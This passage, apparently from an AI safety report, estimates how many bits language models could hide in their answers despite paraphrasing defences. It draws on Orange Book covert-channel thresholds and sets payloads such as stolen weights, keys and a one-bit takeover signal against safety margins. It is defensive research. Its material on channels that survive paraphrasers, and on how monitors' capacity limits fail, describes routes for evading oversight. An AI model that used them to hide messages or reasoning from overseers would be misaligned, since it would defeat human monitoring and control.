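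Factors estimated from past gains fail when a new kind of encoder appears. Suppose that, for the answer with ten places and four wordings in each, testers first used two wordings in five places, which gave 5 bits, and later used two wordings in all ten, which gave 10 bits. The past gain suggests k = 2 and a limit of 20 bits, which is correct if only the wording can vary. But if the answer also contains a list of ten items that can go in any order, an encoder can send another log₂(10!), or 21.8 bits, through the order, and testers could not have estimated this from the past gains in wording schemes.

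### Covert channels in trusted computer systems

Computer security faced a similar problem decades before language models. On a computer with both secret and unclassified files, a program that can read the secrets must not pass them to one that can't. But if the two programs share a table of limited size, the first can fill it to send a 1 or leave room to send a 0, and the second can read the bit by trying to add an entry. Security engineers call such a path a covert channel.

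The US Department of Defense (1985) addressed these channels in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, often called the Orange Book. The section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets three thresholds:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel counts as high-bandwidth. Many computer terminals ran at about this speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device printed it.
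- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings, because slow channels are deeply built into system designs and reducing them further could be very costly.
- Above 0.1 bits per second, the system should be able to record the channel's use wherever possible, so that administrators can detect and correct a serious leak.

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), published by the National Computer Security Center, explains how to estimate a channel's maximum bandwidth. The analyst assumes that only the sender and receiver are running, that there is no noise, and that synchronising them takes no time. The analyst also uses the fastest operations that work in the channel and the shortest measured time for switching between programs. Other programs can reduce a channel's real bandwidth by up to about 75%, so ignoring them can make the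 estimate about four times the rate in ordinary use. This allowance has a known physical cause, whereas k for a language model usually has to cover unknown ones.

The preferred calculation, due to Jonathan Millen, doesn't depend on any particular code. If N(t) is the number of different transmissions that fit into a time t, the capacity is

C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t as t grows.

This is an upper bound calculated by counting, like the 20 bits for ten places with four wordings each. For one shared table in Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix, Gligor reports a capacity of 47.63 bits per second. A simpler formula, which assumes that the sender uses zeros and ones equally often, gives 47.28. For a second channel, the reported capacity is 0.512 bits per second and the simpler formula gives 0.572. If both calculations used the same timings, one of the second channel's figures must be wrong, because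 the capacity is a maximum and can't be lower than the rate of one particular code.

Even a correct calculation covers only the channels analysts have found. Evaluators therefore required a documented, repeatable search, and Gligor recommends searching the source code because a search of the manuals can miss channels. Channels used in parallel can also add up. Ten channels at 0.9 bits per second, each below the threshold of 1 bit per second, could together leak 9 bits per second. The Orange Book did not require developers to consider this. The same problem arises in text when wording, order and formatting can each carry part of a payload.

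Gligor also concedes that no specific policy justifies the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, and argues that the right limit depends on the data. In one of his examples, a system holds 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak less than 0.2% of them in an hour, so he considers that rate tolerable. In the other, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a key in under 11 minutes, and Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second. The two limits differ by a factor of five million, far more than any plausible error in measuring the channel.

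Current US guidance still includes this practice. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces a control from the security catalogue of NIST, the US standards institute, under which organisations identify potential covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. The control statement gives no threshold, and NIST does not include the control in its low, moderate or high baselines.

### Allowances for under-elicitation in AI tests

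METR's example protocol applies the same idea to dangerous capabilities. The evaluator measures a score, adjusts it for further scaling or elicitation, and then compares it with a threshold. The adjustment depends on the decision being made. For instance, a developer who wants to publish a model's weights has to allow for fine-tuning by anyone who downloads them. METR recommends very conservative thresholds because the measurements are uncertain. It gives no general formula for the adjustment.

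More recent guidance combines better testing with a safety margin. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what potential misusers could do and minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that developers must quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in their evaluations and the chance that safeguards fail. A framework template from METR (2025) also includes state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins".

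These provisions concern dangerous capabilities in general. Developers report methods that raise the measured score, such as flexible token budgets in tests of hacking ability, but these methods don't provide a margin for hidden information. Anthropic's paraphrase-and-train test is the only public test of this kind that Anwar and colleagues knew of. It measures a difference in accuracy, not a rate in bits that could be multiplied by a safety margin.

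Testers can also gain a safety margin by having better access to the model than the people they worry about. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that evaluations of the time were extremely likely to miss important threats or under-elicit capabilities. It argues that safety claims are easier to justify if testers can fine-tune a model, or use a version without safety training, and outsiders can't. That advantage disappears if someone steals the weights. It is also weaker when the suspected encoder is the model itself, because the model may have a private scheme that testers can't train it to reveal.

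Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two purposes of elicitation. One is to bound what people could make a model do by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. The other is to bound what the model might do because something in its real inputs unlocks behaviour that the test never triggered. Past gains by human testers are some guide to the first, but little guide to a model that hides messages only when it recognises that it is in real use, because such a model could exceed the working limit without any advance in technique.

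### How many bits a harm needs

Let B be the number of hidden bits that would cause a particular harm, and N the number of answers that could carry them. The working limit rules out the harm only if k × r × N is less than B. The table shows how many answers various payloads would need at the 2 bits per answer from the 2023 paraphrasing experiment, with a tenfold margin, and at the 783-bit entropy ceiling for Llama2-7B-Chat's unparaphrased answers.

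| Payload | Bits | Answers at 2 bits each | Answers at 20 bits each | Answers at 783 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prearranged signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encryption key | 256 | 128 | 13 | 1 |
| Long-running notes | 1 million | 500,000 | 50,000 | about 1,280 |
| One terabyte of weights | 8 trillion | 4 trillion | 400 billion | about 10 billion |

For stolen weights, a tenfold margin is ample if the accomplice sees only answers to their own questions. At a million answers a day, collecting 400 billion would take about 1,100 years, and even at the entropy ceiling the theft would take 28 years. But if the accomplice could read a billion answers a day from a whole service, the times would fall to 400 days and 10 days. An attacker content with 4 bits per weight instead of 16 would also reduce B, and would need only a quarter as many answers.

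At the other extreme, two copies of a model with a prearranged signal might need only one bit to tell each other when to act, and a demonstrated rate of 2 bits per answer already exceeds that. Raising the limit with a larger k can't make the model look any safer. Lower rates don't solve the problem either, because the encoder can repeat the signal over many answers. Even 0.1 bits in total can let a receiver guess a yes-or-no signal correctly 68% of the time, instead of 50%. Roger and Greenblatt accept that one bit may be enough for models to coordinate a sudden takeover, and that limiting capacity is then not a sufficient defence.

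Hidden reasoning needs a number of bits between these extremes, and researchers know that number only for small tasks. The political answers in Roger and Greenblatt's experiment needed at most 4.2 bits, and the hidden running totals in Schulz and colleagues' experiments needed five. Roger and Greenblatt also give a hypothetical example of a larger plan, an attack that depends on a long explanation of software bugs. If text holds at most 2 hidden bits per kilobyte and a model can read at most 100 kilobytes at once, the model can receive at most 200 hidden bits, which is too few for that attack.

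A tenfold margin changes that conclusion. Llama2-7B-Chat's answers have about 0.61 bits of entropy per character, so an efficient encoder could compress about 330 characters of such text, a short paragraph, into 200 bits. With 2,000 bits, it could encode about 3,300 characters, enough for a page of instructions.

Roger and Greenblatt propose that a developer find B by training models to do the dangerous task while communicating openly but with as few bits as possible. If the models exchanged a million bits over three days and still found no way to break into a secure system, the developer might treat a million hidden bits as safe. But this measurement has an elicitation gap too. Success with 1,000 bits proves that 1,000 are enough, but failure with a million doesn't prove that a million are too few, because better models might need fewer bits. The developer should therefore divide the estimate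 of B by a second margin.

### When a measurement expires

A demonstrated rate remains a correct lower bound for the model, paraphraser and kind of text that produced it, but the assumption that capacity is at most k times that rate can fail whenever one of these changes. Gligor describes a similar problem in ordinary computers, where a covert channel's bandwidth depends on details such as memory size, so an operating system that delays certain operations to slow a leak needs new delays when it moves to different hardware.

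A new model may write or read codes that its predecessor couldn't. Further training can also quickly teach an existing model new codes. Schulz and colleagues' model learned to pass five hidden bits almost perfectly within about a hundred training steps, so a test before a training run is weak evidence about the model afterward. The margin can also become invalid if someone publishes a better encoding scheme, even if the developer changes nothing.

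After a developer replaces the paraphraser, the old rate may no longer be even a lower bound. The new paraphraser could remove the tested code and preserve another that the old one destroyed.

Longer answers hold more bits even if the density stays the same. The 2-bit figure for short mathematics answers implies a density of 2.7 bits per kilobyte, so 100 kilobytes would hold 270 bits at that density. The density may also rise, because a longer text gives an encoder more room for error-correcting codes, which can bring its rate closer to capacity.

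Whoever sets a margin should therefore state the conditions it covers and a date or event that triggers a new test. METR intends its margin to allow for improvements up to the next evaluation, and under its 2025 template, developers define such trigger points throughout development and deployment.

### Whether a rough number is better than none

One of the two factors in a working limit of 20 bits per answer is a guess, even though the limit looks like a measurement. A commenter on *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated* raises this objection to capability tests in general. The commenter expects claims that a model can't do something to come to depend on trends in past enhancements and on experts' intuition that the remaining risk is acceptable. The commenter thinks this would be better than current practice but would not solve the elicitation problem.

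The usual reply is that someone has to decide whether to deploy the model. A developer who compares the raw measurement with a threshold has in effect chosen k = 1. That value is the hardest to defend because it assumes that the testers found the best possible encoder and decoder. If the developer states a margin explicitly, others can at least dispute the number.

The developer can avoid some of the false precision by calculating how large k would have to be to change the decision:

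k* = B / (r × N).

Suppose an accomplice receives a million answers a day for a year, each carrying the demonstrated 2 bits. Stealing one terabyte of weights in that time would take a rate about 11,000 times higher, so k* is about 11,000. The entropy ceiling is only 390 times the demonstrated rate, so it rules out the theft without a guess at k, provided its assumptions hold. For a 256-bit key, k* is far below 1, so the key could leak even at the demonstrated rate.

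The guess at k matters when k* lies between 1 and the ceiling ratio. If a harmful plan needed 1,000 hidden bits and the model could read 200 at the demonstrated rate, k* would be 5. Past elicitation gains range from less than twofold to more than tenfold, so they don't show whether a margin of 5 is enough. The developer would do better to lower the ceiling, shorten the text the model can read at once, or test harder than to argue for a particular k.
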